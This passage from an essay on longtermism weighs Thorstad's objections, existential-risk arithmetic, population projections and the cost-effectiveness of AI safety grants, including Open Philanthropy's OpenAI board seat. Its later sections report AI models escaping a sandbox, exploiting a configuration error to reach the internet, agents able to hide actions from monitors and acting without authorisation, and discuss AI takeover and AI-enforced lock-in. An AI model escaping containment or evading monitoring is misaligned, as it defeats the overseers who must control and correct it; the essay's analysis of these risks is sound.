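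Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the epistemic challenge if we simply maximise expected value, but that the case for it may depend on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". This is a serious qualification. He means his figures as minimum credences, and someone who thinks space settlement is likely doesn't need to rely on probabilities that small. But someone who doubts it has to accept a principle that would also let a one-in-10²⁰ chance decide the matter.

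### Why a more dangerous world is less worth saving

Many longtermists think existential risk is very high. Toby Ord puts it at one in six for the century to 2100, and participants in a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by then. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that such high risk is usually a reason against funding work to reduce it.

He starts with a model of Ord's. Each century of human existence is worth $v$, humanity faces the same risk of extinction $r$ in every century, and only centuries that we survive count. (From here on, $r$ is a rate per century.) The expected value of the future is

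$$v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+\dots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20%, this is only four centuries' worth. At 0.1%, it is 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. If we do survive it, we get this century's value plus the future from then on, which together come to $v/r$. The expected gain is therefore

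$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

The level of risk cancels out of the gain. If the risk is 20% and $f$ is 10%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points and survival is worth $5v$, so the gain is $0.1v$. If the risk is 2% and $f$ is the same, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth $50v$, so the gain is again $0.1v$. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only $v$.

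Thorstad's objection that another catastrophe may soon follow the one we prevent rests on a dilemma. If risk stays high, survival is worth less, and if it stays low, there is little danger to remove.

With ten billion people alive, a century's value $v$ is 10¹² life-years, so $0.1v$ is still 100 billion life-years. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the million-dollar pandemic grant beats the health grant if it lowers this century's extinction risk by more than 2 × 10⁻⁹. Todd's estimate of 10⁻⁷ is fifty times that threshold. The 2017 study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie implies a reduction between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which isn't enough.

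By Todd's figure, four fifths of the grant's benefit would come after this century, so the grant would be a swamping option even in Thorstad's pessimistic model. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to be worthwhile. He disputes the claim that such work has *astronomical* value, which would make the details of its cost unimportant.

Pessimists about risk still have less to gain than optimists from reducing it, even if future centuries become more valuable than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains $0.5v$ at a constant risk of 20%, but $50v$ at 0.2%. If value grows with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's model of settlement, the same cut gains about $60v$ at 20% and 75 million $v$ at 0.2%. Growth always raises the value of survival, but much more when risk is low. If each century's value stays constant,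 cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century would gain only about $0.56v$ at a starting risk of 20%.

### Whether the danger will pass

The longtermist's best response is to deny that risk is constant. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity faces high risk now because its technology has advanced faster than its ability to manage it, but the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea.

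Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterwards. A safe future is worth about 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the gain is now about 0.02 × 10,000$v$, or $200v$. If the dangerous period lasts longer, we also have to survive its remaining centuries. With $N$ dangerous centuries and a later risk of $r_l$, the gain is

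$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

The table gives this gain as a multiple of $v$, still with a 20% risk during the dangerous period and $f$ at 10%.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving it. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

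Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a short period of danger. One is that humanity will become wiser, which Ord describes as acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would lower risk by a factor of thousands. A unified world would have more reason to prevent extinction than separate nations do, because each nation counts only its own losses. But a country with a twentieth of the world's population already bears a twentieth of the loss, so unification would make prevention at most twenty times as important from its point of view.

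Another reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in the model the risk comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Some safety technologies are also dangerous themselves. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but countries have good reasons not to, since each would prefer the others to pay.

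Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would survive an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI that had overcome everyone on Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they will take many millennia to build. Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI itself will end the danger, because it raises too many separate questions.

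These objections show that the hypothesis is uncertain, but a longtermist doesn't need certainty. If you have a 1% credence that risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise expect it to stay at 20%, the gain is 0.01 × 200$v$ + 0.99 × 0.1$v$, or about $2.1v$. About 95% of that comes from the unlikely scenario. The constant-risk scenario would contribute more only if Thorstad's arguments lowered the credence below about one in 2,000.

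The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Thorstad along these lines, arguing that if civilisation gets through the next few centuries, it has a reasonable chance of reaching a stable state in which the risk stays very low. If that chance is 50%, the expected length of the future is about half what it would be if stability were certain, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about $100v$ instead of $200v$. For the gain to be only a few tenths of $v$, you have to be about 99.9% sure that civilisation won't reach such a state.

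Thorstad answers that people can't assign a convenient probability to a surprising claim, because even a credence of 1% needs evidence. This is fair, but a credence of one in 10,000 needs evidence too. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues only that the case for the hypothesis is inconclusive, which is compatible with quite a high probability.

Readers argued about the right starting point in the comments on Thorstad's earlier post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). One pointed out that risk must have been low for most of history, since we are still here. If risk is high now, this commenter saw no strong argument that it will stay high rather than come down. Another replied that Thorstad doubts a more specific claim, that a *short* period of danger will be followed by very low risk. This second commenter argued that risk could rise steadily, jump suddenly or oscillate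 for a long time, and so might remain high. The first accepted that oscillation was a serious omission, and allowed that such general reasoning might justify being between 90% and 99.9% sure that the time of perils hypothesis is false. The gain would then be about $20v$ at 90% and $0.3v$ at 99.9%.

It also matters whether risk stays low after it falls. If it drops to 0.01% per century but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred, the safe future is worth about $480v$ instead of 10,000$v$, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about $10v$ instead of $200v$. A commenter under the 2022 post objected that even a constant risk of 0.01% per century makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible, and found this absurd. Thorstad replied that humanity would have a chance of surviving forever only if its risk kept falling, and fell fast. He asked for a model of how that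 would happen. Nobody can observe whether it will, so most of this disagreement is about how much to believe without direct evidence.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies these ideas to published estimates. The first mistake it discusses concerns *cumulative risk*, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time over a long period. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. He claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

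Thorstad objects that this reduction is larger than it sounds. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity needs a risk per century below about two in a million. Estimates for this century are around 100,000 times higher. We can't do much about the risks people will face in a million years, so he thinks we should measure how much an action reduces risk in this century or the next few.

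This is good advice, but whether Bostrom made a mistake depends on whether we live in a time of perils, with high risk now and low risk later. The change in cumulative risk is the reduction in this century's risk multiplied by the chance of surviving all later centuries. If those centuries are safe, a tiny reduction in this century's risk lowers cumulative risk by about as much, and Bostrom's calculation is correct. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the chance of surviving them all is practically zero, so the same reduction barely changes cumulative risk.

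The mistake most relevant to pandemics is ignoring *background risk*, the risk from all other causes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and estimated the biological risk in three ways. Thorstad recalculates the cost per life-year with a total risk of 20% per century, then assumes the money reduces biological risk only in this century.

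| Biological extinction risk per century | Original estimate | 20% total risk, all centuries safer | 20% total risk, this century safer | 1% total risk, this century safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–0.50 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |

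Two of these figures are corrections to his printed tables, which have $5 where the formula gives $0.50 and $13 where it gives $25. In the 1% column, the biological risk in the top row can't exceed 1%, because it is part of the total risk.

The health grant costs $100 per life-year. With a total risk of 20%, the research grant is worse on every estimate if it helps only this century. If the total risk is 1% and biology accounts for at least half of it, the research grant is better, at $25 to $50 per life-year.

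If this century is a time of perils, after which risk falls to 0.01% per century, making only this century safer gives almost exactly the original estimates, because the expected future is again 10,000 centuries long. With a 1% credence in that fall, and a 20% risk otherwise, the cost in the top row is about $12 to $48. In the middle row, though, the pandemic grant beats the health grant only with a credence of nearly 20% at the higher biological risk, or about 50% at the lower one. A small credence in a safe future is enough only if pandemics pose a substantial risk of extinction. If they don't, Tarsney notes, the foundation can probably find a more urgent existential risk to work on.

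Background risk also lowers the estimates of future population used in this debate. The cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes humanity will last 10,000 centuries. With a constant 20% risk per century, the expected number is only 4 × 10¹⁰.

### A shrinking population

The remaining mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring *population dynamics*. Longtermists usually calculate how many people a region could support and assume about that many will live there. This made sense when food shortages were the main limit on population. In rich countries, people now have far fewer children than they could feed. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over 5 births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and it has been below 2 for decades in most developed countries.

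Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing causes extinction. The rough reason is that each generation would be about four fifths the size of the one before. The series 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … adds up to 4, so all later generations together would be about four times as large as the present one.

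In such a world, smaller disasters can also greatly reduce the number of future people. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue in their chapter of the 2025 volume on longtermism that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective "in standard population models". If food and space limit the population, it eventually recovers from a famine or war, and only extinction has a large permanent effect on how many people ever live. But if each generation is a fixed multiple of the last, a war that kills a tenth of humanity also removes about a tenth of everyone who would have come later. According to Thorstad, Alexandrie and Eden find that medium-sized disasters may reduce the number of future lives by between a tenth and a hundredth as much as extinction would. In the comments on his 2022 post, he adds that on some of Eden's models it can be very important to raise children or invest in economic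 growth now.

Thorstad also reruns Tarsney's model with slower space settlement. He supposes that colonists take a thousand years to fill a planet before anyone wants to move on, and that the next star is five light years away. Humanity then spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%. The break-even rate of nullifying events falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145 per year.

This also weakens Tarsney's argument from uncertainty. At the slower speed, a one-in-a-million credence in settlement with a nullifying rate of 10⁻⁶ makes the research grant worth about 0.04 times as much as a health grant, down from 47 times. To be worth more than the health grant, it would need an even less certain assumption, such as a lower rate or a vast population of simulated minds. Thorstad himself observes that digital minds designed to multiply might fill the available space even if humans wouldn't.

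Critics reply that low fertility may not last. They argue that groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population, and that technology could make children easier to raise. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, that children often don't share their parents' preference for large families, and that washing machines and disposable nappies haven't stopped the decline. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will grow to fill the Earth, but weaker reasons to be confident that it will keep shrinking for a thousand years, since the evidence covers only a few generations.

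Suppose the foundation accepts Geruso and Spears's projection that 25 billion people are still to be born, and Todd's estimate that $1 million lowers extinction risk by 10⁻⁷. The research grant then saves about 800 of the people now alive and 2,500 future people in expectation, far more than the 333 the health grant saves. Roughly half of those future people would be born within a century, so the research grant's short-term benefit is larger than its long-term one. It would be the best option but not a swamping one, and the foundation could choose it for the sake of people living this century.

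If the foundation thinks there is even a 1% chance that humanity will instead reach 10¹⁴ future lives, the expected number rises from 25 billion to about a trillion. Long-term effects then dominate again, and nearly all of their expected value comes from a future that the foundation considers very unlikely.

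## Funding work on AI safety

A foundation that finds the case for the pandemic grant too weak can fund work on another existential risk, and longtermists most often choose AI. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence, AI systems that far outperform people in almost every domain. Such systems might seize control of the world to pursue goals nobody intended, or a dictator might use them to stay in power indefinitely. Donors can pay for safety research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, or for policy work, such as getting countries and companies to cooperate.

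### What 100 dollars might buy

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the value of AI safety work, so they start from expert opinion. A survey of 352 AI researchers and another of participants at a conference on global catastrophes both gave a median probability of 5% for an existential catastrophe from AI. To be cautious, Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% for the coming century. They also estimate that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. The billion dollars would then lower existential risk by at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, and 100 dollars would lower it by at least 10⁻¹².

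The table compares this with their estimates for asteroids and pandemics. Bednets save 0.025 lives per 100 dollars.

| Use of 100 dollars | Reduction in existential risk | Lives saved if 10¹⁴ are to come | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.00003 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.02 | about 10¹⁴ |
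| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

On the lowest estimate of the number of future lives, only AI safety does more good than bednets, and it does 4,000 times as much. It would match them even if only 25 billion people were still to be born, which is roughly what Geruso and Spears project if fertility stays low. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20% per century, about 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives are at stake, and 100 dollars spent on AI safety saves 0.04 lives, still more than bednets do. So the objections that most weakened the case for the pandemic grant don't overturn the estimate for AI safety.

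The case for funding AI safety also relies less on tiny probabilities, at least for a whole society. Cyclists wear helmets to reduce a risk of about one in a million over 35 miles, and spending a billion dollars on AI safety would have a better chance than that of preventing a catastrophe. A $10,000 donation has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument is less clear for donations of that size.

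The 1% figure is the weak point of the estimate. The surveys show what experts believe about the danger, but Greaves and MacAskill cite no evidence of how much of it a billion dollars would remove. Their estimate also dates from 2021 and depends on the work being neglected. At that time, they could name only one major foundation focused on AI risk, and it was spending less than $30 million a year.

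### How low the figure could be

Greaves and MacAskill consider what a sceptic would have to believe. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that chance, and 10¹⁴ lives are to come, then 100 dollars saves 0.001 lives, and bednets are better. They call this combination unreasonable, though they admit that the issue is contentious. They also claim, less confidently, that for people with imprecise credences, no reasonable set of probability functions contains one that gives a figure as low as 0.001 lives per 100 dollars.

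A sceptic can accept the 0.1% risk and the 10¹⁴ lives but prefer bednets if she thinks a billion dollars would prevent fewer than one in every 400,000 AI catastrophes. That is still a very pessimistic estimate of what the money would achieve, assuming it can't increase the risk.

DiGiovanni replies that this sort of claim greatly understates how often such work might make things worse. Every number that Greaves and MacAskill multiply is positive, so their result can be very small but never negative. His example is AI control, research on keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it has bad goals. This research might speed up AI development, or make companies complacent about the systems they release. He guesses that working on it could do anything from lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1.

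He adds that even a successful project might do harm. On one set of his guesses, control research lowers the chance that AI takes over by two percentage points and raises the chance of a future under benevolent humans by one. If the future under AI is worth 0.7 on his scale, the research does good overall when the future under benevolent humans is worth 2, but does harm when that future is worth only 0.2.

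DiGiovanni describes these numbers as wild guesses, and a reader can reject some of them. It takes a strong argument to show that a world run by an AI with unintended goals might be over three times as good as one run by benevolent people. The possibility that safety work speeds up AI is much harder to dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no more likely than the opposite. DiGiovanni claims only that this is one of several reasonable views, which is enough to leave the choice undetermined for someone with imprecise credences. How reasonable the view is depends on the project, and one large grant has had nine years to produce results.

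### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals people intend.

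Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect the outcome far more than organisations that only tried to reduce risk. It was willing to invest a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

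Thorstad uses this grant to argue that rapid diminution applies to AI, because the industry is so large and well funded that even wealthy philanthropists may struggle to influence it. By his account, longtermists came to feel that OpenAI was not a strong advocate for safety, and when they complained in late 2023, they lost their seats on the board.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and four days later the company decided to take him back. A committee of the board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the directors had lost trust in Altman, and concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not drive their decision to dismiss him.

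OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but later testimony fits it. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, sued the company, and several former directors testified at the trial. In CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), Helen Toner describes a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

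The episode still supports Thorstad, because Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain oversight. The dispute isn't a direct test of Karnofsky's influence, since he held his seat for only a few years, but it shows how little power a seat can carry. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without consulting it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Directors can hardly make a major product safer if they don't hear about it in advance. Toner and a colleague lost their seats when they tried to replace the chief executive.

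Musk's donations to OpenAI didn't give him lasting control of it either. He sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose and seeking $150 billion in damages for its charitable arm, but a jury rejected the claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he wasn't a typical disappointed donor.

One failed attempt is weak evidence about expected value. If 10¹⁴ lives are to come, a $30 million grant saves as many lives in expectation as the same money spent on bednets when it lowers existential risk by about 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A strategy that worked once in a thousand attempts could easily meet that standard, even though it would nearly always fail. But a strategy that never works would also have failed here, so the attempt doesn't support the 1% figure either. The opportunity has also gone, since investors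 now value OpenAI at $852 billion, about 28,000 times the size of the grant.

### What slowed the laboratories in 2026

AI companies slowed down in 2026, so steering AI development isn't impossible. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

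Donors can't take credit for these pauses on this evidence, since incidents inside the company caused them. They have a better claim to some credit for the fixes OpenAI later reported. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, though the two groups said they hadn't checked the fixes. To credit donors with these fixes, you would need to know how far the groups depended on donations and whether OpenAI would have found the weaknesses without their review.

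On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and a review by independent board members. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement.

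The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and that they aim to have board committees meet by the end of January 2027. Until auditors publish something or cause a company to change a decision, it is too early to say whether the accord constrains the companies.

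Binding rules for AI companies may follow. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, who leads it, said that it was considering whether to require companies to report incidents. As one example, he said that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

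Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord came amid rising concern about safety and mounting calls for regulation. Donor-funded groups may have contributed to those calls, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents, which would have alarmed officials anyway.

If accidents like these frighten companies and governments into acting on safety, the field is less neglected than it was in 2021, and an extra 100 dollars may achieve less than Greaves and MacAskill estimated. But companies that respond to an accident need people who know what to check, and training them takes years. Donors may therefore do more good by having experts and tests ready for the next incident than by trying to persuade companies to act beforehand.

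### Predicting the technology and predicting the grant

Thorstad says that washing out is more likely for AI risk than for asteroid risk, because AI risk has much less evidence behind it and is much harder to forecast. This is true, but a donor needs two kinds of forecast, and one kind has been more successful than the other.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed questions for reviewing its grant to OpenAI, including whether OpenAI still seemed to be among the few leading AI research groups. By 2026, it clearly was. The foundation had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind years before most people had heard of either, even though it said it found it very hard to predict ten or more years ahead.

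It is much harder to tell whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky says that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter adds that it is difficult to establish what any board member changes. The foundation was right about the company's importance, but other things also had to be true for the grant to succeed.

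According to OpenAI's summary, the directors who dismissed Altman expected to ease the company's management problems and didn't foresee that they would destabilise it. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors knew OpenAI from the inside and were predicting only the next few days, whereas a donor who wants to influence an AI company usually knows less and has to predict further ahead.

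The surveys of expert opinion also don't show what a donor's money would change. Even if their median forecast of 5% were perfectly accurate, it would measure only the danger. Nobody can check its accuracy until the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened.

The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These recent incidents make loss of control over AI harder to dismiss as pure speculation, though breaking into a website is very far from ending humanity. They have also made some safety work easier to test. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, found flaws it hadn't known about, and fixed them. Funders of such work can learn within weeks whether it fixes the flaws. But OpenAI then resumed training, so the long-term value of better containment depends partly on what companies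 do once they feel safe.

### When help does harm

The grant to OpenAI could have done harm in at least two ways. It may have helped the company build dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It may also have made the company look safer than it was. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made the second objection at the time. He argued that OpenAI gained mainly from the foundation's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

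The grant's effect on the pace of AI development depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. The commenter who talked to Karnofsky thinks OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway. It would most likely have run short of money sooner, the commenter thinks, and so would have raised its next funds and created its for-profit company earlier than 2019. In that case, the grant delayed OpenAI's move into business. Another participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* compares AI research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one. The grant would add less than that if OpenAI could have paid for many draws anyway, and its founders had spoken of up to $1 billion from other backers. So it is unclear, even in hindsight, whether the grant sped up or delayed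 advanced AI.

Thorstad's other example is the American restriction on exports of computing chips to China. Longtermists lobbied for it, he says, and it may have worsened relations between two powers that already distrusted each other. The restriction might lower the risk from AI by slowing a dangerous race, or raise it by making an agreement on AI harder to reach. Greaves and MacAskill recommend policy work partly because it could help countries cooperate, so a donor who funded both that work and lobbying for export restrictions might be paying for projects that undermine each other. American officials also had their own reasons to restrict exports, so the lobbying may have had little effect.

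The table shows how likely an AI safety project must be to backfire before funding bednets is just as good. The calculations use Greaves and MacAskill's 1% figure and assume that a project that backfires raises the risk by as much as a successful one lowers it.

| Future lives | Risk from AI | Lives saved per 100 dollars if nothing backfires | Chance of harm, as a share of the chance of helping, that makes bednets as good |
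|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 100 | 99.975% |
| 10¹² | 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5% | 2 | 98.75% |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 0.04 | 37.5% |

In the top row, AI safety is better than bednets unless harm is almost as likely as help, so a donor with precise probabilities can accept a serious risk of backfire and still prefer AI safety. In the bottom row, bednets are better even when a project is only 40% as likely to harm as to help. Thorstad's doubts about the size of the future therefore make his doubts about backfire far more important.

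The risk of backfire also varies a great deal between projects, which a single figure for "AI safety" does not show. A donor who funds a leading laboratory's general research has to weigh the influence she gains against the speed the laboratory gains. Funding outside tests of existing systems carries much less of this risk, though even good tests can encourage a company to go faster.

### Whether the known options are good enough

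Many longtermists think option unawareness is no longer a problem in AI safety, because they already know of dangers from AI and good ways to reduce them. Thorstad answers that many of their opponents doubt both claims and would see AI as a prime example of an area where nobody has found a swamping option.

An opponent who thinks safety research is useless knows about it but disagrees about its value, so the objection isn't really one of unawareness. It belongs with the doubts about influence and backfire. If those doubts are wrong, a donor already has a swamping option.

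Unawareness of consequences is a more serious problem. Open Philanthropy's published summary gives many reasons to expect the grant to do good but doesn't discuss whether the money might speed up dangerous research. Hoffman's criticism appeared the same year, so at least one possible harm was easy enough to think of. Others were much harder to think of, since few people in 2017 would have listed AI agents applying for visas as a problem to prepare for.

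The foundation's partial answer was that much of its other work on AI aimed to build a field that could respond to many different situations, and that it gave this priority over any single line of research. Researchers who can examine an unfamiliar system are useful whether that system files visa applications or hides its actions from monitors. But building such a field also has side effects, since people who learn how AI systems work can use that knowledge to improve them. A donor can reduce this problem, though not eliminate it, by choosing work that companies wouldn't use to make their products more capable.

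### Counting only people alive now

If advanced AI could kill everyone within a few decades, most of the people it would kill are already alive. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the interests of the present generation are enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. On this view, you don't need longtermism to support work on AI safety.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a simple version of the calculation. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do, even if future generations counted for nothing. One percentage point of eight billion people is 80 million lives, so that limit is about $2,900 per life. If bednets cost $4,000 per life saved, the limit would be $320 billion.

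Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate doesn't meet either limit. If a billion dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, each percentage point costs a trillion dollars, or $12,500 for each present life saved. Bednets save about three times as many lives per dollar. The result changes if the risk is closer to what the surveyed experts believed. The table still assumes that a billion dollars prevents 1% of catastrophes.

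| Risk from AI | Present lives saved per billion dollars | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.3% | 240,000 | $4,200 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 4 million | $250 |

If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, funding AI safety does 16 times as much good for people alive today as funding bednets. This comparison counts every life equally, although the average adult has fewer years left than a child saved from malaria. It also assumes that the catastrophe would come soon. If it came in 2100, most people now alive would already have died of something else.

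A government can justify the spending much more easily than a donor can, because it doesn't have to show that the money does more good than bednets would. A risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 saves about 3,400 of the 340 million people in the United States. At the usual value of $9 million per statistical life, that is worth about $31 billion, or 31 times the cost, even without counting foreigners or future people.

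This case avoids some of the difficulties that longtermism faces, because it doesn't require estimating how many people will live in a million years or whether their lives will be good. Other difficulties remain, since a project that makes AI more dangerous is as bad for people alive now as for their descendants, and the 1% is still a guess. Some people may also care about future generations without being longtermists. One commenter on the post remarks that common-sense ethics already includes concern for future generations, and that it supports doing far more about existential risk than the world does today.

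An AI safety grant that prevents extinction saves the eight billion people alive now and everyone who would have come later, so its long-term benefit exceeds its short-term benefit whenever more than eight billion people are still to come. At 10¹⁴ future lives, the long-term benefit is 12,500 times as large, and even at 4 × 10¹⁰ it is five times as large. If the grant is also the best use of the money, swamping longtermism is true of the decision. Even so, at a risk of 5%, a donor who ignored the far future would also have chosen AI safety over bednets.

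Thorstad says that most of the options longtermists give as examples of swamping are not near-best in the short term. He notes that the longtermists Shulman and Thornley may disagree, and calls their position controversial. If they are right about AI, longtermism may not change the decision in its most prominent example.

Longtermism would still change how much to spend on AI safety. Each further percentage point of risk reduction will cost more than the last, and someone who counts only present people should go back to funding bednets once the price of a point passes $320 billion. If 10¹⁴ lives are to come, a longtermist who pays a trillion dollars for the same percentage point is paying only a dollar per life.

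## Institutions and values that advanced AI could make permanent

Effects fade partly because rulers die, their heirs change course, subjects rebel and foreign armies invade. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it falls into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one hole, and advanced AI might create others by keeping an institution or a set of values in place for millions of years. The studies of bombed cities would then be a poor guide to what will last from this century, and longtermism could be true of decisions that have nothing to do with extinction.

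*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that advanced AI could make institutions and values permanent. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It calls a feature of the future locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. It claims that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution to pursue some goal, the institution could keep pursuing it for at least millions of years. The paper argues that this is feasible but says little about how likely it is.

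### How AI could keep an institution going

They start from what has ended states in the past.

| What ends institutions now | Example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | One institution dominates the world, so no outsider can defeat it |
| Death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and copies survive accidents |
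| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | The institution controls the best technology, or stops research |
| Rebellion | Armies stage coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials |

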